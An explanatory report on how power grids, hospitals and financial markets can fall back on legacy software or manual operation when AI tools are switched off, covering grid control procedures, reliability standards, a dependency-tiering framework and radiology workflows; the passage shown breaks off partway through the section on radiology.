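# Manual and Legacy Fallback for Power Grids, Healthcare and Financial Markets When AI Is Switched Off

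## What AI does in the three sectors and what remains without it

Power grids, hospitals and financial markets ran on people and rule-based software long before they used artificial intelligence, and much of the older equipment is still in place. A fallback is how a service continues, fully or in reduced form, when a system it normally uses is unavailable. When that system is an AI, the fallback may be a legacy system, the older and usually rule-based software that did the task before. It may also be manual operation, in which people make and carry out the decisions, with or without ordinary computer tools. A service is in a degraded mode when it follows a plan for running with less capacity, speed or accuracy than usual.

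How much the fallback has to do depends on what the AI was doing. Advisory AI makes recommendations for a person to act on, so that person is still there when the AI is switched off. Closed-loop AI acts directly on equipment, orders or accounts, so there may be nobody in place to take over.

### The power grid

A grid has to match generation to consumption from second to second, and several layers of control do this at different speeds. The fastest are protection relays, substation devices that measure current and voltage and open a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second of a fault, without instruction from a control room. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) shows operators remote measurements, refreshed every few seconds, and lets them operate equipment from a distance. The energy management system (EMS) is control-room software that uses SCADA data to estimate the state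 of the whole grid and test what would happen if a line or power plant failed. Automatic generation control (AGC) adjusts power plants every few seconds to hold frequency and the agreed power exchanges with neighbouring grids. Even a drop of 0.2 hertz on a 60-hertz system is a major event, according to *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory review of AI in transmission and distribution.

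In their standard form, all of these layers use fixed formulas and settings rather than machine learning. AI has mostly been added around them, for forecasting, sorting alarms and documents, and deciding which equipment to repair first.

ERCOT, the grid operator that manages about 90% of Texas's electric load, described its AI tools in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One of the two tools in use forecasts how much charge the state's grid batteries will hold, and the other forecasts how much power large flexible customers will draw. Both look two hours, a day and a week ahead. A third tool, for detecting faulty market prices, was still in development, and a rule-based program does that job now. ERCOT listed real-time support for operators' decisions only as a possible future use. It called its own adoption of AI slow, partly because engineers find it hard to see how the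 models reach their results.

Other operators have gone further, though their tools are also mostly advisory. California's grid operator was piloting an assistant that reads outage reports and summarises their likely effect on the grid, which operators otherwise work out by reading the reports themselves. PJM, which runs the largest regional grid in the United States, uses a Google tool called HyperQ to check applications from new power plants. Khan (2026), PJM's chief strategy officer, wrote in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* that "we're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid".

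Closed-loop uses do exist. Stewart and colleagues describe an AI system at Entergy Louisiana that uses smart-meter data to reroute power and isolate faults, and has reportedly prevented 536 outages. Their description also covers forecasting which transformers are close to failure so that crews can replace them, and it does not separate the outages that each function prevented. Without the forecast, crews go back to replacing transformers on a schedule or after they fail, but if the automatic switching is lost, somebody has to notice the fault and reroute the power while customers wait. Products that would let AI adjust protection settings by itself are also on the market, but the same review describes utilities as cautious about full autonomy and advises that such high-consequence actions may need a manual fallback.

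The effect of switching off AI is easiest to see in forecasting. Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, is moving from traditional weather models to a Google AI model, according to a September 2026 article in trade publication Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*. The utility's finance chief said that a one-degree error can shift demand by about 100 megawatts, and that a shortfall could cost up to $100,000 an hour in emergency power. Google's representative conceded that physics-based forecasts do well for 24 to 48 hours and lose accuracy after that. If this is right, a utility that returned to the older models would see little change in tomorrow's forecast but a worse one for next week. The harm would be mainly financial, at least while emergency power was available.

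Even regulators are unsure how widely utilities use AI. In September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses, noting that the actual extent "remains unclear", as Utility Dive reported. An expert quoted by Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) go much further than the operators do in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment. They write that AI is becoming essential to managing the grid and that, as it displaces labour, people will have fewer opportunities to intervene or reverse course. This is partly a forecast, and the deployments that ERCOT and PJM describe are consistent with a grid that would run less efficiently without AI but would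 still run. However, these are only two of many organisations, and neither account covers any AI that vendors have built into the equipment of local utilities.

### Hospitals

The central system in a modern hospital is the electronic health record (EHR), which holds patient records and carries orders, results and prescriptions. Radiologists read scans from a separate imaging archive. Pharmacy systems check each prescription against the patient's allergies and other drugs, and control the cabinets from which nurses take medicines. A surgeon usually controls all of a surgical robot's movements from a console.

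In healthcare, too, AI mostly supplements existing systems. Image-reading software marks a suspected stroke or bleed on a scan and moves it up the radiologist's queue. Other programs estimate which patients are about to deteriorate, or draft notes from consultations for the doctor to correct and sign. Most drug-interaction checks use an older method, looking up drugs in a table of known conflicts, although newer tools add learned predictions. These uses are advisory, but some software that screens for diabetic eye disease issues a result without any clinician reading the image. A clinic that relies on such a tool may have no one on site who can read the images without it.

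When the advisory tools are switched off, radiologists can still read scans from the archive, though perhaps later and without the software's marks on the images. Whether the readings are as good as before depends on the radiologist. Deskilling, the loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided after relying on automation, can weaken a fallback even when all the necessary staff are in place.

### Financial markets

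A trade passes through a chain of systems. Order-entry software at a bank or broker checks the order against the firm's limits and sends it to the exchange. The exchange's matching engine pairs it with an opposite order by fixed rules, normally best price first and then earliest arrival. A clearing house called a central counterparty (CCP) then becomes the counterparty to both buyer and seller and collects margin, a deposit in case one of them defaults. Settlement, the exchange of securities for cash, follows a day or two later. Firms and exchanges also have kill switches that cancel a firm's open orders and block new ones.

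In financial markets, matching and settlement follow rules that every participant must be able to predict, which leaves little room for a learning system. The firms on either side of a transaction are the main users of AI, which helps them decide what to trade and how to split large orders, scores credit applications, and screens payments for fraud and money laundering. Much of this is closed-loop, meaning the system acts without human approval, because a trading program that waited for a person to approve each order would be useless.

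*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) cites a survey published in November 2024 by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which found that around three quarters of British financial firms were already using AI. More than half of the uses involved some autonomous decision-making, but only a small fraction were fully autonomous. The survey predates the models that firms now buy, so its figures are more likely too low than too high.

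### Three levels of fallback

What remains after the AI has gone can be older software, people with ordinary computer tools, or people with paper and telephones.

| Sector | Older software | People with ordinary computer tools | People with paper and telephones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Statistical demand forecasts, rule-based alarms | Operators work from SCADA and EMS displays | Control room telephones power plants and substation crews |
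| Hospitals | Table-based drug checks, scans queued by urgency and arrival | Radiologists read every scan on screen, doctors type their own notes | Paper charts and prescriptions, results by telephone |
| Financial markets | Rules engines for payment screening, simple order-splitting programs | Traders enter orders by hand, analysts review payments | Orders by telephone, written tickets |

Switching off an AI tool leaves the underlying computers running, so clinicians can still open the EHR and grid operators still receive SCADA data. Paper and telephone fallbacks are meant for computer failures. A hospital's downtime procedure, for example, is a written plan for working on paper or read-only copies when its computers are unavailable. Losing the AI alone is in most cases much milder than losing the computers, and reports of ransomware attacks or data-centre failures therefore overstate its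 effects. They may also understate how long the loss would last and how widely it would spread. Computer failures usually end within hours, days or weeks, while a withdrawn AI may never come back. A single supplier's withdrawal could also affect thousands of organisations on the same day, so that none of them could borrow staff or capacity from a neighbour.

Fallback also requires that the older software still exist, and some organisations keep it on purpose. Stewart and colleagues report that the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, is developing an AI tool that could shorten its studies of new power plants by up to 80%, and that applicants will still be able to choose the conventional study. Elsewhere, organisations buy AI to replace the older program and don't budget for maintaining it.

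### Who can switch it off

Users, suppliers and governments can all switch off AI. A user can disable a tool that misbehaves. A supplier can retire a model, end a contract, cut off an account or go out of business. A government can order a supplier to stop providing a tool or users to stop using it. The amount of notice also varies. Suppliers commonly announce the retirement of an old model version months ahead, while a revoked access key stops working within minutes. Current products do get switched off, as when two Anthropic models went out of service in June 2026.

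Who can switch off an organisation's AI depends on how the organisation got it. Stewart and colleagues distinguish utilities that build a model themselves, those that buy one or buy a tool with a model inside, and those that install devices such as smart meters with AI on board. A utility that runs its own model on its own servers can lose it only if the utility or a government decides to switch it off, while one that rents a service over the internet can lose it through a decision made in another country. Small utilities mostly buy because they lack the staff to build, and they have little power to negotiate terms. Security standards happen to give the core of the grid some protection. ERCOT lists them as a limit on its use of cloud services, which keeps remote suppliers from being able to switch off its critical systems.

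### Shelby's framework

Organisations need a way to tell which AI tools they could lose without much trouble. Shelby, writing in July 2026 about British and European financial firms, starts by distinguishing an AI system that deserves trust from a service that can survive losing its AI. A bank's AI can be accurate, fair and well documented, and the bank can still be unable to cope without it.

The framework sorts each AI component by how easily the firm could do without it. A dependency is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and in acceptable time. It is degradable if the firm could keep a reduced service going without the AI, by hand or with a rules engine for instance, and could make the change before the disruption became intolerable. It is irreducible if no workable fallback exists, so that losing the component means losing the service.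 Shelby then crosses these classes with criticality, meaning how badly the loss would damage a service that customers or the market need:

- Tier 1 holds dependencies of high criticality that are irreducible. The firm should tell its board about them, plan its exit and try to engineer its way out.
- Tier 2 holds those of high criticality that are degradable or substitutable. Here the firm should rehearse the fallback regularly.
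- Tier 3 is for low criticality and irreducible, where the danger is that a minor tool gradually becomes an important one.
- Tier 4 is for low criticality and substitutable, and ordinary monitoring is enough.

The descriptions of the tiers do not mention a dependency that is degradable and of low criticality. Its natural place is Tier 4.

The paper's most useful claim is that a written fallback plan does not protect a firm unless the firm also provides the resources to carry it out. Human oversight counts only if the firm staffs the fallback with people who can still do the work without the AI and who practise often enough to keep that ability. Otherwise, Shelby calls the fallback fictional and the dependency irreducible, regardless of what the firm has recorded in its register.

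Transaction monitoring is a critical service. A firm might, for example, replace the rules engine that screens payments with a machine-learning model. If the firm keeps the old engine in working order, the dependency is degradable and belongs in Tier 2. If it has decommissioned the engine and has no other non-AI way to screen payments, the dependency belongs in Tier 1. The model is the same in both cases, so the tier depends on what the firm did with the old engine, a decision that may have seemed routine at the time.

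The same slide happens gradually in customer service. A firm with an AI assistant and a full contact centre is in Tier 2, but each cut to the contact centre moves it toward Tier 1. The energy supplier Octopus reportedly has a chatbot that handles 44% of customer inquiries, the work of about 250 people, according to Stewart and colleagues. If the chatbot stopped, Octopus would have to find roughly that many people.

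The framework is conceptual and has little data behind it. Its examples are invented, its two scales rely on judgement, and Shelby acknowledges that finer measurement is still to come. The three classes are not specific to finance, though, and fit a control room or a radiology department fairly well. The weakest class is "substitutable", because it assumes that another provider still sells a replacement. That is reasonable when one company retires one model, but a government order covering every model of a certain kind would remove the substitutes too, and a firm that had planned to switch would need a non-AI fallback.

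### Silent degradation

AI can also degrade silently, which means it keeps answering on time while its answers get worse, so no outage alarm sounds. This may happen because conditions no longer match the data the model was trained on, or because the supplier has changed the model without changing its interface. In Shelby's illustration, a lender moves into a new group of customers. The credit model still scores every application promptly and every availability measure stays normal, but the scores fit the new customers less and less well.

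Shelby regards this as the characteristic way AI fails, but it also happens without AI. ERCOT's existing check on market prices is rule-based, and some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months.

When an AI system degrades, it is hard to know when to start the fallback. An outage forces the switch, but with degradation somebody has to decide that the AI has become bad enough, and the proper comparison is with the fallback, not with the AI's best past performance. A weakened fraud model may still catch more fraud than the old rules engine, in which case reverting makes things worse. To compare the two, the firm needs current measurements of both, so it has to keep running the old method on at least a sample of cases. In Shelby's framework, the firm sets the threshold in advance, regularly tests the model on cases with known answers, and monitors whether incoming data still resembles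 what the model has seen before. This is much harder with a model rented from outside, because the firm cannot inspect its workings and the version may change without notice.

The sectors also differ in how soon they discover that an AI system is failing. A grid operator can compare a demand forecast with actual demand within hours or days, and so can catch a drifting model within the week. A lender learns that it misjudged a borrower when the payments stop, perhaps a year later. A missed tumour may go undetected until the patient returns with symptoms. When feedback is slower, people rely on a failing system for longer and have had less practice by the time they take over.

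### Kinds of evidence

No whole sector has yet lost its AI at once, so the evidence on how each would cope is indirect. Written procedures and rules record what an organisation intends to do and what it must have ready, but not whether anyone can do it. Real withdrawals of AI services are the closest evidence, though each has so far affected a limited set of users, many of whom could switch to another supplier. Outages of other computer systems are plentiful and well recorded, and they show how staff behave when their tools vanish without warning, but they usually disable far more than the loss of AI would.

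Studies of human skill measure how well people perform a task after the AI is gone. They isolate the effect, but only on one task at a time and often with few participants. Staffing calculations estimate how many people and hours it would take to replace a lost tool, and their accuracy depends on assumptions about how fast people work. Surveys ask managers how ready they believe they are. Drills test that belief, usually on a date everyone knew beforehand.

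## Written procedures for running a power grid without AI

Control rooms had written procedures for losing their computers long before they had AI. An operator that loses only its AI needs the least drastic of these procedures, because all the older control systems still work. It may need the more drastic ones if those systems also fail, or if a supplier has built AI into control software that cannot run without it.

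In North America, a balancing authority matches generation to demand within its area, a transmission operator runs the high-voltage lines, and a reliability coordinator monitors a wider region and can give orders to both. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards they must follow, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States.

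### Forecasts and reserve

Many power plants take hours to start, so a grid operator has to estimate tomorrow's demand today. Without an AI forecast, the operator can put temperature, wind and sunshine from an ordinary weather model into a statistical formula fitted to past demand. ERCOT describes linear regression, which finds the straight line that best fits past data, as one of the simplest ways to forecast demand from temperature and time of day.

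For a similar-day forecast, the forecaster finds a past day of the same kind, such as a working Tuesday in July with similar weather, copies its hourly demand and adjusts it. If tomorrow is expected to be two degrees hotter and each degree usually adds 400 MW in the afternoon, the forecaster adds 800 MW to the afternoon hours. The method works badly when no past day matches well, as with a midweek holiday or an unseasonal storm.

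Forecasting from similar past days also works poorly for some newer kinds of demand. Stewart and colleagues point out that a data centre's consumption depends on its computing work rather than the weather or the time of day. ERCOT's two AI forecasts, of battery charge and of large flexible customers, both cover quantities that are hard to predict from past days. Without these forecasts, staff could ask the owners for schedules, or assume the worst case and keep power plants ready for it.

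A loosely worded government order to switch off AI could also remove the fallback. ERCOT counts linear regression as machine learning. The definition in United States law, which Stewart and colleagues quote, covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" toward objectives set by people. On a broad reading, this definition includes a regression formula from the 1980s.

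When forecasts are less accurate, the operator holds more reserve, meaning generation that is running below its limit or can start quickly. As a hypothetical example, suppose demand is 50,000 MW and switching off the AI raises the standard forecast error from 2% to 3% of demand, or from 1,000 to 1,500 MW. An operator that holds reserve equal to two standard errors would have to raise it from 2,000 to 3,000 MW.

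If errors follow a normal distribution, demand exceeds the forecast by more than two standard errors about 2.3% of the time, or roughly 200 hours a year. An operator that kept only 2,000 MW of reserve after its forecasts worsened would cover 1.33 standard errors. Demand would then exceed the forecast by more than the reserve about 9.1% of the time, or 800 hours a year. Most of those shortfalls would not cause blackouts, because the operator could import power, start more plants or pay customers to use less before disconnecting anyone.

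The extra 1,000 MW is probably too high, because operators also hold reserve against errors in wind and solar forecasts, and independent errors partly cancel out. If the standard error for wind and solar stays at 1,200 MW, the combined error rises from √(1,000² + 1,200²) = 1,562 MW to √(1,500² + 1,200²) = 1,921 MW. Two standard errors then rise from 3,124 to 3,842 MW, or by about 720 MW. At an assumed price of $10 per megawatt per hour, the increase would cost about $173,000 a day. The loss threatens supply only when there are no spare plants, for instance in a heat wave when everything is already running.

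### Analysis without AI advice

Without AI to summarise outage reports and sort alarms, operators review both themselves and rely on the energy management system (EMS) for warnings. They also have standing operating guides with responses that engineers worked out in advance. For example, if a particular line is out and the flow on another exceeds a stated limit, operators reduce output at one specified plant and raise it at another.

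The EMS starts with state estimation. Thousands of instruments send in measurements, of which many are slightly wrong and some are missing. A state estimator uses them, together with a model of the network, to calculate the voltage and phase angle at every bus, as NERC's *Real-time Assessment* (2017), a guidance document for control rooms, defines it. (A bus is a junction where lines and equipment meet.) In the standard method, the program searches for the voltages and angles, together written *x*, that minimise

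J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

Here zᵢ is an instrument's measurement, hᵢ(x) is the reading that circuit laws predict for that instrument if the grid is in state *x*, and σᵢ is the instrument's usual error. Dividing by the square of the error gives accurate instruments more weight.

On a short line with negligible losses, the meter at one end might read 502 MW, with a usual error of 1 MW, and the meter at the other end 496 MW, with a usual error of 2 MW. The first reading gets a weight of 1 and the second a weight of ¼, so the best estimate of the flow is (502 + 124) ÷ 1.25 = 500.8 MW. When one reading is far from the value the others imply, the program marks it as faulty and solves again without it.

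Contingency analysis uses this estimate to model the loss of one line, transformer or power plant at a time and check whether anything else would be overloaded. Suppose line A carries 600 MW and line B carries 500 MW, B can carry 900 MW in an emergency, and 60% of A's flow would shift to B if A failed. B would then carry 500 + 0.6 × 600 = 860 MW, which is within its limit. If the flow on A rises to 700 MW, B would carry 920 MW after a failure, which is over the limit, so the operator has to change the output of some power plants while both lines are still in service.

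Neither calculation needs AI. The inputs are circuit laws, equipment ratings and known instrument errors, and the engineer Fred Schweppe published the estimation method in 1970. However, Stewart and colleagues mention a proposal to use generative models to estimate conditions in parts of the grid that have no instruments. Without such a model, engineers would enter typical values for those parts and accept a rougher estimate.

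Transmission operators and reliability coordinators must complete a real-time assessment at least every 30 minutes, using current data to check the grid's condition and what the next failure would do to it. The rule lets them choose the method. According to NERC, a small operator may use limits from earlier studies, or factors like the 60% above, if it updates them as the grid changes.

The rules also partly address silent degradation. NERC's *Reliability Coordinator Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* requires coordinators to have criteria for judging the quality of their analysis, a way of showing that quality, and actions to take when it is poor. These requirements would apply to any AI tool a coordinator used in its assessments. Setting the criteria is the difficult part. ReliabilityFirst (2023), one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards, was still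 asking operators how they recognised stale data, how they told a data fault from a model fault, and when they would stop trusting the state estimator.

### When the EMS fails

If the energy management system's analysis stops but measurements still arrive, a transmission operator can watch its own alarms and rely on the reliability coordinator, whose software covers the same lines. Its engineers can also run offline studies by opening a saved model of the grid on an ordinary computer, entering the current demand, generation and line outages, and calculating the flows. If some measurements are missing but the software still works, the state estimator can often fill the gaps, and staff elsewhere can phone in the rest. If both the measurements and the analysis are lost, NERC's guidance also includes sending people to critical substations.

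The 30-minute rule still applies throughout. Under the guidance, an operator can reuse an earlier assessment if conditions have not changed significantly, as long as it has defined beforehand what counts as a significant change and set a time limit. This makes the rule easier to meet, but an operator without its measurements will have difficulty telling what has changed.

Offline studies are also slow. One organisation in a joint FERC and NERC study (FERC, 2017) was planning an offline model that staff would update every several hours with readings from field crews. An assessment run on that model every half hour would mostly reuse old data.

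The coordinator's help depends on a working data link and an accurate model of the operator's network. A joint review of nine control rooms, which FERC announced in 2021, looked at how operators make assessments after losing data or tools. In its slides on the review, ReliabilityFirst asked what happens if the links between control centres fail, and how an operator can be sure that the coordinator has its entire model. If both organisations use the same AI supplier, the coordinator may lose the tool at the same time as the operator.

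### Balancing by telephone

AGC works from a figure called the area control error (ACE), which shows how far a balancing area is from doing its share. Leaving aside a small correction that the western grid adds, the formula is

ACE = (NIₐ − NIₛ) − 10B(Fₐ − Fₛ) − Iₘₑ

NIₐ and NIₛ are the actual and scheduled net interchange, the power flowing out of the area minus the power flowing in. Fₐ and Fₛ are the actual and scheduled frequency. B is the area's frequency bias, a negative number in megawatts per 0.1 Hz that describes how much support the area must provide when frequency changes. The factor of 10 converts B to megawatts per hertz. Iₘₑ corrects for known meter error.

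Suppose that an area is exporting 120 MW less than it agreed, frequency is 59.98 Hz against a schedule of 60 Hz, the bias is −50 MW per 0.1 Hz, and there is no meter error:

ACE = −120 − 10 × (−50) × (59.98 − 60) − 0 = −120 − 10 = −130 MW

The negative sign means the area is generating too little, so the operator has to find another 130 MW. Of this, 120 MW makes up the missing exports and 10 MW is the area's contribution to raising the frequency.

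The frequency term also prevents unnecessary corrections. If a plant in a neighbouring area had failed and frequency had dropped by the same 0.02 Hz, the first area's generators would have responded automatically and exported about 10 MW more than scheduled. The first area's ACE would be 10 − 10 = 0, so its operator would not adjust the plants.

Without automatic generation control (AGC), an operator reads the flows on the lines to neighbouring areas, calculates the area control error (ACE), and telephones the plants. The operator might ask one plant for 60 MW, a second for 40 MW and a third for 30 MW, wait for their output to change, and calculate again. A plant that can raise its output by 10 MW a minute needs six minutes to deliver 60 MW, whereas AGC corrects every few seconds. Some of the organisations in FERC's study had a backup ACE program that receives the line flows by a separate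 route, so their operators would not have to collect the readings by telephone.

This slower control is workable because governors, the speed controls at each power plant, respond to frequency within seconds and need no signal from the control room. NERC's balancing standard also gives operators some time by letting ACE stay outside its limits for up to 30 consecutive minutes. Telephone orders also have full authority. Under NERC's *Transmission Operations*, a transmission operator keeps its area reliable through its own actions or by issuing operating instructions to others.

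The number of plants is a bigger obstacle to dispatching by telephone. ERCOT manages about 1,250 generating units, and one person making one-minute calls would need almost 21 hours to reach them all. In an emergency, a control room would call only the large plants that can change output quickly, or the companies that run several plants each, and leave the rest at their last setting. Telephone dispatch works much better on a grid with a few hundred large plants than on one with thousands of batteries and solar farms.

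*Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System and Supervisory Control* (2017), from the North American Transmission Forum, an industry association, assumes a loss of EMS and SCADA across several regions for several days. In a small survey, transmission companies ranked 11 functions by how much they would need them. Voice communication with other organisations came first, calculating area control error (ACE) third, state estimation and contingency analysis eighth, and forecasting demand and wind last. Forecasting is the main use of AI in control rooms, so the ranking suggests that operators could run the grid without AI for a few days, but it does not show that they could do without good forecasts for months.

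### Crews in place of SCADA

FERC's study is the most detailed account of running a grid without SCADA. It asked eight organisations how they would restart their grids after a blackout if SCADA and the EMS were also down, a scenario that the December 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's grid had made more pressing. All eight said they could carry out their restoration plans, though more slowly and with more people.

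Grid operators would first send crews to the most important substations, such as those next to large power plants and those where lines from neighbouring grids arrive. One organisation had sorted its substations into three groups in advance. Skilled staff would stay at the base substations around the clock and drive fixed routes from there to inspect a second group. They would visit the remaining sites only for a specific reason, such as storm damage.

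At each site, the crew reads the voltages, looks for damage and checks the charge left in the backup batteries. A crew member phones the readings to the control room and switches equipment by hand when an operator orders it. Some companies have printed forms for the readings. At one company, crews always carry the restoration procedures in their vehicles, and some companies keep printed instructions and diagrams at the substations. Other utilities are moving away from paper. Dairyland Power Cooperative's AI platform assists inspectors through augmented-reality glasses, according to Stewart and colleagues. A utility that adopts such a tool would be wise to keep its printed procedures.

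In the control room, extra staff use the calls to track the state of the grid. Some mark up large paper diagrams or move coloured pins to show which lines are live, while others keep a log or enter plant output in a spreadsheet that calculates the remaining reserve. Staff also have to convert units, because substation meters generally show amperes and control room operators work in megawatts. A reading of 500 amperes on a 230-kilovolt line corresponds to √3 × 230 × 0.5 = 199 megavolt-amperes, or nearly 199 MW if almost all of that is useful power. One organisation's operators used printed conversion tables for this.

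NATF's team concluded that nobody could keep up manual operation indefinitely, partly because the people reading the meters would also be needed to repair the system. Substation batteries typically last at least eight hours, but all eight organisations expected full restoration to take more than a day even with SCADA, so some had installed generators at key substations. Most organisations planned 12-hour shifts, with a maximum of 16 hours, at sites that often have no food, water or toilets.

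The procedures also depend on people being able to talk to each other. Organisations had satellite phones and their own radio networks, but they worried that mobile networks would be overloaded and that satellite capacity would be short. *Widespread Loss of Communications in Grid Systems* (Guttromson, Donnelly and Trudnowski, 2018) examines the worst case, in which no communication works, and concludes that changes to the grid could preserve a moderate level of preparedness, at extra cost. NERC has since prepared guidance for power plants in that situation, and the guidance was on the agenda of its *Reliability and Security Technical Committee Meeting* (2024).

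FERC's findings probably show the industry at its best, because the study team picked organisations it regarded as competent and that had been through blackouts or severe storms. The team read their procedures and visited them but did not watch a restoration. Most of the eight organisations had not included a loss of SCADA in their restoration training.

### Backup control centres and certified operators

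The main rule on losing a control room is NERC's *Loss of Control Center Functionality* (EOP-008). It requires each reliability coordinator, balancing authority and transmission operator to have a written plan for continuing to work when its main control centre is lost. FERC approved the second version in January 2018, and a later filing by FERC still lists that version among the approved standards.

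A reliability coordinator needs a complete backup control centre, either its own or another organisation's. Balancing authorities and transmission operators may instead contract for backup services, provided that these include monitoring, control, logging and alarms. The backup plan has to cover tools, data links, voice communication, power supply and security, and operators must be able to have the backup fully working within two hours. The plan must also state who decides to move and how staff will manage the risk to the grid in the meantime. Assessments of the grid are still due every 30 minutes, so around four may fall due during the move.

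Every organisation must test its plan once a year, measuring how long the transfer takes and running the backup for at least two continuous hours. A two-hour test is enough to reveal a missing password or a dead data link, but it shows little about how staff would cope in the second week of running on the backup. If one of the two centres is out of service, the standard does not require a third. An organisation that expects to be without one of them for more than six months has six months to submit a plan for replacing it.

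EOP-008 protects against losing a building or its equipment, but it would protect less well against losing a supplier. The main and backup centres must not depend on each other, but the standard doesn't prevent both from depending on the same outside company. Operators must keep the backup consistent with the main centre, so an AI tool used in one is likely to be used in the other. If the supplier withdrew the tool, moving to the backup would not restore it.

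The fallback also depends on trained operators. A separate NERC standard, PER-003, requires organisations to staff their real-time desks with operators who hold a NERC certificate for the role, and EOP-008 extends this to the backup site. Operators earn the certificate by passing an exam on subjects such as balancing, transmission and emergency operations, and keep it through continuing education. A certified operator knows what ACE is and what to do when it is negative. However, the certificate does not show that the operator has recently balanced an area by telephone, or has ever worked a shift without the desk's AI tools.

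The European Union's network code on emergency and restoration, Regulation 2017/2196, has similar requirements. Each transmission system operator must have a backup control room at a separate location and be able to move there within three hours, compared with two in North America. Critical tools, including state estimation, frequency control and the analysis of possible failures, must have backup power for at least 24 hours. The code does not distinguish between tools that use AI and tools that do not. Under a companion regulation, European operators train and certify their own control-room staff instead of sending them to a common examination.

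### Closed-loop devices when commands stop

NERC's standards cover the high-voltage grid, but most closed-loop AI is in local distribution networks and on customers' premises. Smaller utilities have moved quickly to cloud services, and probably to AI, partly because regulators watch them less closely, according to Stewart and colleagues.

Automatic switching after a fault is already in service, for example at Entergy Louisiana. Trading software that uses machine learning, such as Tesla's Autobidder, often decides when large batteries charge. Virtual power plants are groups of home batteries, car chargers and thermostats under common control, and the companies that run them use forecasts from similar software to decide when to call on each device. Closed-loop AI for emergencies on the main grid is at an earlier stage. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) has worked on HADREC, a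 research system that uses deep reinforcement learning for real-time emergency control.

When the AI stops sending commands, each device falls back on its own settings. No single rule fixes what those are, and they vary with the manufacturer and the owner. The usual arrangements are these:

| Device | Usual state when commands stop | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution switch | Stays open or closed as it was | Network remains in an unusual layout |
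| Protection relay or recloser | Trips on the last settings loaded | Settings suit conditions that have passed |
| Voltage regulator or capacitor bank | Returns to local automatic control or stays where it is | Higher losses, voltage nearer its limits |
| Large battery | Holds the last command until a timer expires, then goes idle or follows a local schedule | Runs empty, or stops when the grid needs it |
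| Home battery, car charger or thermostat | Finishes the current event, then returns to the owner's settings | Many devices change at once |

A switch can safely hold its last command, but a battery that does the same may run out of charge. A battery discharging at its full power of 100 MW with 200 MWh left will be empty in two hours, and the operator then loses 100 MW, perhaps at the evening peak. A timer that sets the battery to idle after five minutes saves the remaining charge, but the operator loses the 100 MW sooner. The better choice depends on whether the control room can still reach the battery another way, such as through SCADA or by phoning its owner.

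One home device has little effect on the grid, but thousands can switch on at once. If 20,000 car chargers have been waiting for an AI's instruction and all resume at 3 kW, demand jumps by 60 MW. Designers can stagger the restart. IEEE 2030.5, a communication standard for such devices, lets them randomise when a command starts and ends, and provides a default setting for a device to use when no command is in force.

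Automatic switching is most vulnerable to an AI shutdown partway through a sequence. Suppose the AI has opened two switches to isolate a damaged section of line but stops before closing a third to supply the customers beyond it. Those customers stay without power until somebody notices, checks that the neighbouring line can carry them, and closes the switch by SCADA or by hand. The protection settings on that neighbouring line may also need changing, because it now serves more customers over a longer distance. A utility can test these defaults before relying on them by cutting the control link to a single feeder while a crew stands by.

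## Written procedures for diagnosis, medication and surgery without AI

Hospitals, like grid operators, wrote most of their fallback procedures for computer failures. Staff who lose the electronic health record (EHR) or the network need paper forms, telephones and people to carry messages between departments. When only the AI is lost, they can usually keep working at the same screens, and switching to paper charts would slow them down unnecessarily.

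### How AI fits into the reading of scans

A radiology department uses two main systems. The radiology information system (RIS) lists examinations and holds reports, and the imaging archive (PACS) stores the images. AI usually runs on a separate platform that copies new scans from the archive, analyses them and returns the results to both systems. The AI may flag a suspected abnormality, move the scan up the radiologist's worklist, or replace a human reading.

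How much time a department loses without AI depends on which of these jobs the AI was doing. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* summarises a review by Momin and colleagues of 38 studies of AI that sorts scans. Software that reordered the worklist cut the wait for a finished report by 43.7%, while software that only displayed a notice cut it by 7.6%.

Switching off the AI can also leave scans unread. Before it had AI, a department would normally add a scan to the worklist for reading when the radiographer, who takes the images, marked the examination as complete. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, a 2026 consultation draft for British departments, describes a workflow in which the radiographer's entry instead starts the AI analysis, and the scan joins the human worklist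 only when the AI platform sends a message that it has finished. The college calls this message essential for patient safety. If the platform stops, the message never arrives, and the scan doesn't reach the worklist unless the radiology information system (RIS) has another trigger. The draft has no procedure for an AI outage.

A department with this arrangement should therefore first change the trigger back, so that the radiographer's entry sends each scan straight to the worklist. Staff then have to compare the scanners' lists of completed examinations with the worklist to find the scans that were waiting for the AI when it stopped. The department could also prepare for an outage by setting a time limit, so that a scan with no AI result after, say, ten minutes goes to the radiologist anyway.

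### Returning to human priority and human readers

Without AI, the simplest way to order the worklist is first come, first served. The emergency department in *The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation* worked this way until 2018, when it installed software to detect bleeding in the brain. Radiologists can also sort by information in the RIS, such as the patient's location, the type of scan, the referring doctor's specialty and how urgent that doctor considers the request. A radiologist on call can display only the CT and MRI scans of emergency patients and inpatients.

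Clinicians need clear labels to set priorities. *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* describes doctors' urgency information as often incomplete or ambiguous, with requests marked "critical", "ASAP" or "STAT" and no clear ranking among them. A written procedure can fix this by giving each label a deadline, perhaps 15 minutes for a suspected stroke, an hour for other emergency patients and the same day for other inpatients.

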